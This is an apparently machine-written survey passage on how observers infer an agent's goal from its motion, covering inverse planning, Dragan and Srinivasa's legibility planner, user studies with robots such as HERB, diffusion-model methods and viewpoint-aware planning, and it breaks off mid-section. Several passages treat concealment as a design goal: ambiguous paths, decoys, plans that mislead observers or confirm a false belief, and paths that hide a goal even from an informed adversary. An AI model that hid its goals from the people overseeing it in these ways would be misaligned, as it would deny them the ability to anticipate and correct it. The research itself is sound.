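# Agents that reveal or conceal their intentions: transparency and legibility as design choices

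## How an observer reads a goal from behaviour

An agent's behaviour gives observers information about its goal. When a robot arm starts towards the left of a table, the cup on the left becomes a likelier target than the plate on the right, and a person sitting at the table can act on that guess before the arm arrives. Researchers in robotics, automated planning (the part of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal), reinforcement learning and game theory design some agents so that an observer infers the goal early, and others so that an observer infers it late or wrongly. Both kinds of design are useful. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, note that a person who knows an agent's objective and can foresee its behaviour can plan around the agent or exploit it.

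In the usual model, an agent (a robot, a program or a person) has one goal from a set of candidates. An observer knows the candidates and starts with a prior belief, which is a probability for each goal before the agent acts. The observer then treats each of the agent's moves as evidence and revises the probabilities. This requires some assumption about how an agent with a given goal would behave, because without one no move would count for or against any goal.

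### The assumption of efficiency

Psychologists found a candidate for that assumption in infants. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) calls it the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal under the physical constraints. The principle draws on an experiment reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely et al., 1995), in which infants watched a computer animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over a rectangle to approach a large circle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it took the new straight route. Psychologists read longer looking as a sign that an event has violated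 an expectation, so the infants had apparently expected the circle to take the straight route once nothing blocked it.

Later work has found similar results. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked about 28 per cent longer at an agent that took a difficult action than at one that took an easy action towards the same goal. Efficiency also involves more than distance. Csibra and Gergely report in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and that they do not necessarily prefer a short path if it means squeezing through a narrow gap. Infants apply the efficiency principle to robots, boxes and flat shapes as well as to people, so an observer can read a goal from a machine's movements without assuming that it has a mind.

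Some of the wider claims for the principle have weaker support. An earlier study found that 14-month-olds copied an odd action only when the adult had freely chosen it, so they seemed to be reasoning about efficiency. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and found the opposite pattern, which they attributed to distraction. Their objection concerns imitation, which the looking-time results do not depend on.

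*'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) uses an everyday case to show why an observer needs such an assumption. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup could be trying to fill the cup, empty the bottle or measure the water, and the pouring alone doesn't show which. Predicting the next action from a known goal is just as uncertain, since a goal such as making coffee can be reached in countless ways. Assuming that the agent acts efficiently narrows the possibilities in both cases. The assumption can also lead an observer who misjudges the agent's abilities or the obstacles it faces to attribute the wrong goal.

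### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and finds efficient actions to achieve it, while their observer starts with the actions and infers the goal. For each candidate goal, the observer calculates how probable the actions seen so far would be if the agent were pursuing that goal in a roughly efficient way, then multiplies by the goal's prior probability, as Bayes' rule requires. The model assumes that the agent favours more efficient actions but doesn't always take the most efficient one, and a parameter, β, sets how strong this preference is.

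A compact version for robot motion comes from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They let the probability of a path fall exponentially with its cost. The probability of seeing a particular unfinished path, given a goal, is then the share of all routes to that goal that begin in that way, with cheap routes counting for more. Adding up every route is impractical, so they let the cheapest one stand for the whole sum, which ignores how many nearly-as-cheap alternatives there are. In words, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior times the exponential of minus the wasted cost. In symbols:

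P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)])

Here C is the agent's cost so far, V_G(now) is the lowest remaining cost of reaching goal G, and V_G(start) is the lowest total cost from the starting point. The sign ∝ means that the observer then divides by the sum over all goals so that the probabilities add up to 1. The square bracket measures how much effort the agent has wasted if its goal is G. With no waste, the goal keeps its prior weight, and each wasted unit multiplies that weight by about 0.37.

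### A worked example

An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move has a cost of 1. The two candidate goals are the top left and top right corners. Each is six moves away, and the observer gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The real goal is the top left corner.

Two of the shortest routes take six steps each. The left-first path goes left twice and then up four times, and the up-first path goes up four times and then left twice.

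After one step of the left-first path, the agent is five steps from the left corner, so the waste for that goal is 1 + 5 − 6 = 0. The right corner is seven steps away, so the waste for it is 1 + 7 − 6 = 2. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, which gives the left goal a probability of 1/1.135, or 0.88. A second step to the left raises the waste for the right corner to 4 and the probability of the left goal to 0.98. The probability then stays at 0.98, because each move up brings the agent one step closer to both corners. On the up-first path, the waste for both goals is 0 for the first four steps, so the observer continues to give each a probability of 0.50.

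| Step | Weight | P(left goal), left-first path | P(left goal), up-first path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The last row is a legibility score of the kind Dragan and Srinivasa propose, which is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the path. The scores are far apart although the paths are equally long, so an agent can reveal or conceal its goal without travelling farther. This depends on the grid having several equally short routes to each corner. On an open floor the straight line is the only shortest route, and an agent that wants to be clearer or vaguer than the straight line must take a longer path.

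The exact figures also depend on the observer's priors and on β, which is implicitly set to 1 in the example. An observer who expects stricter efficiency, with β = 2, would reach 0.98 after one step, while one with β = 0.5 would reach only 0.73. If the observer initially gave the right corner a probability of 0.8, the left corner's probability would be 0.65 after one step left and 0.93 after two.

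Waste can be defined in more than one way. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) extend legibility from motion to general task planning. They divide the lowest cost of reaching the goal by the lowest cost of a plan that reaches it and contains the observed actions. One step left scores 6/8 for the right corner, because it turns a six-step route into an eight-step one. With this ratio, two wasted steps count for less on a long journey than on a short one, whereas the formula above treats them alike.

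### How closely people follow the model

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 such clips, the predictions of a model with one fixed goal, like the formula above, had a correlation of 0.82 with the average ratings. The correlation was 0.97 for a model in which the agent could change goals along the way, and 0.96 for a crude rule based only on the last move.

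That near-tie makes the last-move rule look better than it is, because all the models made similar predictions on most clips. They differed more when the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one. After the dot had gone round a wall and ignored a gap in it, people rated the goal that justified the longer route nearly twice as likely as the other. They were using the whole path, which the last-move rule cannot do. But when the next move clearly pointed to the other goal, people switched to it, and the fixed-goal model did not. That model fitted even less well in a second experiment, which asked people to judge in hindsight what goal the agent had earlier. Its fit was 0.57, against 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

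For a designer, this means an early signal can lose its effect. The left-first path avoids this problem because none of its later moves is evidence against the left corner. If a path started clearly and then drifted towards another goal, the fixed-goal formula would give it a higher score than people would.

### Legible, predictable, explicable

Different fields named these properties separately, and the names overlap. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) classify the properties mainly by what the observer already knows.

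Behaviour is legible to the extent that an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Predictability and explicability concern an observer who knows the goal or believes they do. Behaviour is predictable if that observer can tell what the agent will do next, and a plan is explicable if, as a whole, it fits the observer's own model of what the agent should do.

The grid shows how the three properties differ. There are 15 shortest routes to the left corner, and all of them are explicable because each is as efficient as the observer expects. None is predictable at the start, since the observer cannot tell which of the 15 the agent will take. After "up four" only one shortest completion remains, so an observer who knows the goal can predict the last two moves exactly. An observer who does not know the goal has still learned nothing about it from those four moves,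 so they are illegible to that observer.

Chakraborti and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a plan that is inexplicable but predictable. Their robot cannot move backwards, and its arm might hit a wall on the direct route, so it takes a longer one. An observer who does not know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. But once the robot has started the detour, it has only one way to finish, so the rest of the plan is easy to predict.

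Concealment is behaviour chosen to keep an observer from inferring the goal, and in this taxonomy it is the opposite of legibility. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes delaying a confident correct guess from prompting a confident wrong one. The first corresponds to keeping several goals plausible, and the second to promoting a decoy. An agent can also hide its plan when its goal is known, as when observers know a convoy's destination but not its route.

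Transparency, the broadest of the terms, means openness about goals, plans or decision rules through any channel, including a plain statement. Some planning papers, including work by Chakraborti and colleagues, use it as a synonym for legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa observe that roboticists tended to assume that motion that matches expectations must also make the goal clear, and that one earlier definition of legibility required both. The up-first path is a counterexample because it is as efficient as any observer could expect, yet for four steps it does not help the observer tell the goals apart.

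### One set of beliefs for all the measures

Sreedharan and colleagues later derived most of these properties from a single Bayesian account. Their observer holds several models of the agent, which may differ in goal or in other respects, and an extra hypothesis that the agent fits none of them. Under that hypothesis, every behaviour has the same low probability. Behaviour is explicable when the observer assigns low probability to the extra hypothesis, legible when the observer assigns high probability to the true goal, and predictable when the observer assigns high probability to the moves the agent then makes. An agent deceives by lowering the probability the observer assigns to the true model, and obfuscates by keeping the observer uncertain, as measured by entropy. On the grid, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit at a probability of 0.50 and 0.13 bits at 0.98.

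The extra hypothesis corrects a defect in the goal-inference formula. The term for the path already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The formula therefore gives 0.88 for the left corner whether the agent went left once or went left, right and left again, since both routes end on the same square, but a person would begin to wonder about the second route. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that when motion becomes too strange, people may conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else. Infants may react similarly. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* cites evidence that inefficient action can keep infants of seven to twelve months from seeing behaviour as goal-directed at all.

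Suppose, for simplicity, that the option "none of these" has a constant weight of 0.018, the same as a goal that implies four wasted steps. Its probability is 2 per cent after one step left and 11 per cent after left, right, left. After two more alternating steps it reaches 47 per cent, equal to that of the left corner. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible, which limits how far an agent can exaggerate its movements to be clear.

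On their account, an agent can be explicable even when its real model lies outside anything the observer has considered, as long as it acts as the observer expects. Its behaviour then looks sensible but confirms a false belief. They compare this to a white lie.

### Channels, and observers who know the agent's habits

Movement is the easiest channel to model, because a designer can reasonably assume that people expect short paths. Choice of action is harder to model, because people differ widely in how they think someone should carry out a task. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that expectations learned from a crowd will suit any one individual, and add that volunteers who label plans as expected or unexpected may be reporting what they would like instead. Explicit signals, such as speech or an image of the robot's next action projected into the scene, can spare the agent a detour, though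 they can also be false. A fourth channel is readable code, which lets an observer inspect the agent's decision rule and work out what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

To manage an observer's beliefs through any channel, an agent has to reason with the observer's model of the agent. Persiani and Hellström call this a second-order theory of mind, in which the robot estimates what the observer thinks the robot is doing. If the observer believes that the robot cannot turn left, the observer will not draw the conclusion from a left turn that the robot's own calculations predict.

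Most of this work assumes a naive observer, who expects the agent simply to take efficient routes to its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues state explicitly that their observer does not expect to be modelled by the agent. An informed observer knows or has learned the agent's policy, including any habit of concealment. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal.

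A disguise that works on a naive observer can fail against one who knows how the agent chooses its paths. Suppose that the agent takes the up-first path whenever it wants the left corner, and goes straight to the right whenever it wants the right corner. After seeing the first step up, a naive observer still gives each corner a probability of 0.50, but an informed observer knows that the goal is on the left. To hide from the informed observer as well, the agent must begin in the same way whichever corner it wants, which on this grid makes neither path longer. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a demanding form of this as security, in which the planner produces the same observations for every goal in the set, so that an adversary who reruns the planner with each goal in turn learns nothing. A partner who knows the agent's habit of going up first can use it as a perfect signal that a naive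 bystander would miss.

Observers who know an agent's motives also treat its odd behaviour differently. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people who know an agent is trying to be legible may forgive a detour because they can attribute it to an attempt to communicate. The observer is then reasoning about an agent that is reasoning about the observer, and each further layer of such reasoning makes the calculation harder.

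## Robot motion planned to show its goal

A robot can use the goal-inference formula to work out how clearly a given path would show its goal to an observer. To move legibly, it also has to find a clear path among all those that reach the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa solved this problem in work published in 2013 and 2014 by making legibility a quantity that a motion planner can maximise, much as ordinary planners minimise distance or effort. Earlier roboticists had mostly approached legibility indirectly, by making motion more familiar, keeping the arm where people could see it, or borrowing devices from animation, such as a wind-up before an action.

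### Two scores for one path

Both of Dragan and Srinivasa's scores start from a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to economise on. The predictability score is

predictability = exp(−C)

The most predictable path is therefore the most efficient one, and the score falls exponentially as a path becomes less efficient. On the five-by-five grid, every six-move route scores exp(−6), and an eight-move route scores about a seventh of that. Since all 15 shortest routes score the same, the score measures efficiency, and it works as a measure of predictability only where one route is clearly the best, as on an open table.

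The legibility score is the average, weighted towards early moments, that came to 0.95 and 0.53 for the two grid paths:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, and for continuous movement an integral replaces the sum. The probability in the score also depends on C, so both scores use the same guess about what people consider efficient.

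### From a straight reach to an exaggerated one

On the grid, a program could score all 15 shortest routes and pick the best. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa's planner gradually improves a single path, using a method called gradient ascent. It starts with the most efficient path, stored as a list of points. For each point, it calculates the direction that would raise the legibility score fastest and moves the point slightly that way. A smoothing term spreads each shift along the rest of the path, so that the path bends without kinks. The planner then repeats these steps on the new path, sometimes thousands of times.

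Their main example shows which way the points move. A hand reaches for one of two objects, and the cost is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. This cost favours a straight line at a steady pace, and the lowest remaining cost from any point is half the squared distance to the object. When these values go into the goal-inference formula with equal priors, most of the terms cancel and leave

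ln(P(target) ÷ P(other object)) = d × x

Here d is the distance between the two objects, and x is how far the hand has moved sideways, in the direction from the other object to the target. Shifting any point on the path that way makes it more informative, so repeated shifts turn the straight reach into a curve that swings out on the target's side before coming back to the target. Animators have long used exaggeration to make a character's intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the robot's exaggeration emerged from the optimisation, without their programming it in.

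The layout of the scene determines how much the planner exaggerates the motion. The planner produces a wider swing when the objects are close together or close to the hand. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest an outer object. People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, but in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples the planner sends it much closer to one than they would expect, because moving to that side distinguishes the target from the alternative. The method can also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the result may depend on the starting path.

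### Why the score needs a cap

The equation above sets no upper limit on x. Suppose the two objects are 2 units apart and 4 units ahead of the hand, which starts midway between them. The table shows what happens if the path curves smoothly outwards from the straight line.

| Size of bulge | P(target) halfway through | Cost of path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight) | 0.73 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 9.1 |
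| 1 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 48.0 |

The first half-unit of bulge adds 0.15 to the probability and very little to the cost. Going from 2 units to 4 adds less than 0.01 to the probability and more than doubles the cost. Because the planner maximises only legibility, it accepts any gain, however small, regardless of the cost, and given enough rounds it would send the hand far off to one side. *Generating Legible Motion*, the 2013 paper in which Dragan and Srinivasa introduced the planner, proves that in such cases the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

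The squared cost is partly responsible. If people judged efficiency by distance alone, the difference in remaining distance could never exceed the distance between the two objects, so the probability would have a ceiling. On the grid, the ceiling is 0.98, which the left-first path reaches after two moves. If the grid had another column on the left, a third step left would take the agent one move farther from both corners, so the probability would stay at 0.98.

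The deeper fault is in the model of the observer, which leaves out the possibility that a person might conclude the robot is heading for neither of the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost, C ≤ cap, and call this limit a trust region because the model can be trusted only for paths within it. Once a path reaches the cap, the planner removes from each further change the part that would raise the cost. In the example above, a cap of 11 would stop the arc at a bulge of about 1. They acknowledge that the cap keeps the planner away from the paths where the model fails but does not correct the model. Sreedharan and colleagues later made a more direct repair by adding a "none of these" hypothesis to the observer's beliefs, so that the observer's growing doubt lowers the score itself.

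### Testing the scores on viewers

Dragan and Srinivasa first checked whether their predictability and legibility scores agreed with people's judgements. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them slowed-down videos of a character reaching towards one of two neighbouring objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person with the head cropped out. For each character, the researchers prepared one path that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

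To measure legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, since the type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The effect was weaker for the human character. Viewers of the person's exaggerated reach usually guessed correctly but took longer to answer, and Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people lose confidence quickly when a human moves even slightly oddly.

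A separate set of viewers drew the path they expected, then watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched that expectation. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones, again a small effect. The result held for the dot and the person but not for HERB, whose legible path matched expectations at least as well as the predictable one. Some viewers had drawn HERB reaching in a straight line, and others had drawn a path closer to the exaggerated curve.

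To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, so it would reach from the side. Another also expected it to reach from the side, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move stiffly, one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support. The straight-line cost function did not match what people expected of this robot, and no single cost function would have suited all five.

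This is a serious difficulty because every probability in the legibility score depends on the cost. A robot could learn each person's expectations from demonstrations, but that is hard for arms with many joints. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa instead had people learn from watching the robot. Familiarity made its motion significantly more predictable, but how much it helped depended on how natural the motion already was.

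### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the cap in a second experiment. They made seven versions of a dot moving towards one of two goals. In one the dot moved straight, and the other six had caps that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom watched a 28-second video of one version and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. After the researchers removed incomplete responses and those from people who failed an attention check, 297 remained.

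The cap accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than the choice of path had in the first study. Every version with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight path, and the average score peaked at a cap of 40. Legibility did not fall significantly at higher caps, even at 320, although the researchers had expected it to.

At a cap of 320, people tended to answer either very early or at the very end. This suggested that the middle of the path might be confusing those who had not yet decided, and that the measure was missing this. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the movement and could not choose when to stop it. They then named the goal, rated their confidence and said how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. Confidence and accuracy were higher at a cap of 40 than at 320 or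 for the straight path. Belief in "neither" was much stronger at 320 than at 40, which is the reaction the cap is meant to prevent.

The value of 40 applies only to this experiment, because it depends on the units of cost and the positions of the goals. In other settings too, a moderate departure from the efficient path makes the goal clearer, but exaggerating beyond some point causes confusion. Dragan and Srinivasa list how to choose the cap for a new situation as an unsolved problem, and suggest basing it on the user or on how ambiguous the scene is.

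### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people work beside a robot, a very different task from stopping a video. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients from bins of the same colour.

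Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. Predictable and legible motion came from the two scores. Functional motion came from a standard planner that only reaches the goal and avoids collisions, often by a roundabout route. The researchers generated several functional paths and chose the least legible, so the comparison shows how bad such a planner can be but gives little evidence of its usual performance. For a given reach, all three kinds took the same time.

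In the critical order, the third of four in each round, the cups stood close together and far from the robot. Participants identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, with the cups well apart, participants did equally well with both kinds of motion because the straight path was already clear enough.

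The earlier start did not reliably lead to an earlier finish. Fifteen participants completed the task sooner with legible motion, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some people who had guessed the cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They had read the signal correctly but did not fully trust it, and checking used up part of the time they had gained. Practice might reduce the checking, but the study was too short to show whether it does.

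Twelve participants preferred the legible motion overall. Their ratings of fluency, trust and safety did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, but functional motion was rated worse on every scale. Some people thought its erratic path had a purpose and described the robot as searching, playing or trying to trick them.

The researchers also asked participants how well each motion had matched their expectations, and the answers contradicted the theory. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more expected, and some described the straight reach as inefficient, even though the robot's predictable motion in the practice round should have led them to expect straight reaches. When 16 other people watched videos without having to infer anything, about 70 per cent chose the predictable motion as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people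 who find a motion easy to work with come to believe they would have predicted it. A questionnaire about predictability given after a joint task therefore partly measures how well the task went.

### When an early signal goes unused

These founding studies asked people to name a goal as soon as they could, or gave them a reason to. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had 60 participants each supervise a seven-jointed arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they saw fit. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly, along paths optimised on Dragan and Srinivasa's score. It was also either competent, succeeding in 75 per cent of attempts if left alone, or incompetent, succeeding in 25 per cent.

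The researchers expected people to correct a legible robot earlier and to judge better whether it was about to fail, but found no evidence of either. The robot's competence mattered more than its legibility. People failed to correct 11 per cent of the incompetent robot's upcoming mistakes but only 3 per cent of the competent robot's, perhaps because they held the competent robot to a higher standard.

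With only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Another possible reason is that legible motion saves time for people who act on the first sign of a goal, as the tea-makers did, and these supervisors mostly waited. When they corrected a legibly moving arm, it had on average already covered 84 per cent of its path if it was competent and 96 per cent if it was not. By then almost any path has revealed its goal. Half of the planned failures were also near misses, in which the arm headed for a spot close to the right hole, and exaggerating the motion to separate one hole from another does little to expose those.

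### Learning legible motion from examples

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner needs the lowest cost of getting from each point on the path to each candidate goal. With the squared-speed cost, a short formula gives this value, and the planner can run in real time even for an arm with seven joints. There is usually no such formula for a robot with many joints moving among obstacles, so the planner must approximate the value. Much recent work avoids this problem by training a model on example movements.

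The usual tool is a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible movement remains. In *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), Bronars, Cheng and Xu trained one on human demonstrations of reaching for different goals. While generating a movement, their system combines the network's predictions for those goals to steer the movement towards the target and away from the alternative. The robot can then produce the clearest kind of movement in its examples without a hand-written cost function. Like the original planner, though, it always aims for maximum clarity.

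Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let users adjust how clearly a robot's path shows its goal. The user sets a number from −1 to 1, where 1 gives the most legible path, 0 a predictable one and −1 the most ambiguous. To train the system, they generated many curved paths to each target and scored them with a simplified model of an observer. The model places a bell-shaped probability curve around each goal and compares the curves' heights at the robot's position, so a goal is more probable the closer the robot is to it. They ranked the paths by score, with early points counting most, and spread the ranks evenly between −1 and 1. One diffusion model learns to generate a path with the requested rank, and another turns the path into robot actions.

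The simplified observer behaves much like Dragan and Srinivasa's. With two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the odds again depends only on how far the robot has moved sideways, so this score also rewards ever wider swings. The training examples replace the trust region, because the system learns only from curves that stay within set bounds. A value of 0 marks the middle of a ranking, which matches what people expect only if the examples spread evenly on both sides of the direct path.

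In simulated reaching tasks, Shi and colleagues set the number to 1 and compared their system with competing ones. For one of the targets in a flat scene, their system scored 1.96 on a measure based on distance from the wrong object, against 1.97 for Legibility Diffuser and 1.54 for an ordinary diffusion model. Results in three dimensions were similar, and every system reached its target each time. As Shi and colleagues lowered the number, the paths became steadily more ambiguous by their own score. The study shows that the system can control its score, but it included no human viewers and so did not test whether people would notice the gradations. Negative numbers make the system conceal its goal, as discussed in "Hiding a goal with ambiguous paths and decoys".

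*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses between legible and efficient motion based on the scene, so no one has to adjust it. The program draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise it takes an efficient path. The researchers left an existing diffusion model unchanged and attached two small networks to it, one trained on the most legible fifth of 200 example movements and the other on the most efficient fifth. The table gives their simulated results for an arm reaching for one of two blocks. Scores run roughly from 0 to 1, relative to the range in the training examples.

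| | Distance from wrong block, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Distance from wrong block, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Switching system | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the switching system gave up some separation but was much more efficient. In clear scenes, it was the most efficient of the three. This fits the tea study, in which exaggeration did not help when the cups were well apart. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser themselves because its official code was unavailable, so their results may understate its performance. They also ran their own system on a real arm, which took about five seconds to compute a movement, but they have not yet tested it with human observers. The earlier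 studies asked people directly, while this one used distance from the wrong block, which is easy to calculate, as a proxy for legibility.

Whether exaggeration is worthwhile also depends on more than the layout of the scene. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines walkers who may be distracted, a case covered in the section "Observers who see little, move about or are distracted".

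### Showing a belief about someone else's goal

In all of this work, the robot has a goal and the person has to infer it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a robot that has no goal of its own. In shared autonomy, a person, often someone with a motor impairment, steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what the person wants and helps. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards the tissue looks just like help towards the cup. A user who cannot tell whether the robot has understood has to keep steering, even when the robot could finish alone.

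Liu and colleagues make the robot's help reveal its guess. Since nobody can predict the user's next input, the robot cannot plan a complete path in advance, so they score each small action as it comes:

legibility of an action = ln P(action | inferred goal) − ln P(action | most confusable other goal)

Both probabilities come from a model of how a user with that goal would steer. If moves on the five-by-five grid followed the same kind of model, a first step to the left would score 2 for the left corner and a first step up would score 0. The robot then multiplies each action's legibility by a weight, λ, adds the action's progress towards the goal, and chooses the action with the best total. With λ at 0, it behaves like an ordinary shared-control system. The weight limits exaggeration much as the trust region does, but it balances inefficiency against legibility instead of setting a maximum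 inefficiency.

The robot also adjusts how much the user's input counts towards the combined movement. The user's share is normally 60 per cent, but it can fall to 20 per cent as the robot becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the inferred goal. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets close together. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the program paused and people reported whether they felt the robot had understood them and which target they thought it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people felt understood in 38 per cent of trials and named the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent, little better than chance. With λ at 5, both figures rose to 96 per cent, and with λ at 10, they rose to 99 per cent. People also steered significantly less in both legible conditions.

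Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 made almost no difference to how well participants understood the robot's motion. They rated its behaviour as more intuitive at 10, but their ratings of the collaboration were practically the same, and some found the stronger setting too assertive. The trust-region study had found that exaggeration became confusing beyond a certain limit, whereas here some participants disliked the motion even though they still understood it perfectly well.

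Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised ratings of intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10 and reduced joystick effort by 27 per cent, but the average movement took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. In the simulation, Liu and colleagues averaged effort over the time spent steering. If the arm study did the same, total effort fell by only about 18 per cent, because the movements lasted longer. The extra second may still be worthwhile for someone who tires easily at a joystick.

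The experiments used only two targets and did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target. A clear movement towards the wrong target should help the user notice the mistake sooner. But high confidence reduces the user's share of control as the arm approaches that target, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

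## Observers who see little, move about or are distracted

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner assumes an observer who stands still, pays attention from the start and sees the robot's exact position throughout. People who share a building with a robot seldom observe it this way. A diner may be facing away from the kitchen, and someone using a phone while walking down a corridor has to get past the robot as well as work out what it is doing. Such differences affect which movements are informative and sometimes what the person needs to know.

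### Planning for one point of view

If a robot swings its arm directly away from an observer to signal its goal, the observer can barely see the swing. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) solves this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees, and evaluating the path in that image. The legibility score is otherwise unchanged. In the paper's example, an observer at the side sees one bottle behind another, so the farther bottle appears higher. The planner therefore raises the arm to show that it is reaching for the farther bottle, where the original planner would have swung it sideways.

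Objects can also hide the robot for part of its path. The model assumes that the observer knows how long the robot has been out of sight and averages over the places it could have reached. Nothing the robot does while hidden can change that average, so the planner stops exaggerating there and exaggerates more where the observer can see the robot. Once the robot reappears, the observer's belief depends on where it came out and what it does next, not on the route it took while hidden.

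Suppose a screen hides the bottom row of the five-by-five grid, but the observer knows where the agent started. The left-first path makes both of its informative moves behind the screen. The probability the observer assigns to the agent's actual goal stays at 0.50 for two steps and reaches 0.98 only when the agent emerges on the left, so the path's legibility score falls from 0.95 to 0.69. If the agent instead goes up once, left twice and then up three times, it scores 0.79, the highest score any shortest path can reach with the screen in place.

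Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their planner on online viewers, who guessed the goal of a moving dot or a simulated arm at three points along its path. In one test, a screen with a small window hid part of the dot's route. The 94 viewers identified the goal significantly better when the dot passed behind the window than when it followed the original planner's path, which missed the window. As the model predicts, the difference was largest at the second point and had almost disappeared by the third, when the dot was back in view.

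With the arm, viewers named the correct object 44 per cent of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint, and 20 per cent when it had not. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm movement alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

### A path fitted to one customer

A robot waiter has to deal with several viewpoints at once. In 2022, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned paths for a restaurant in which each customer sees only part of the room. They gave every point on a path a weight for how well a particular customer could see it:

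visibility = max(1 − angle ÷ 60°, 0)

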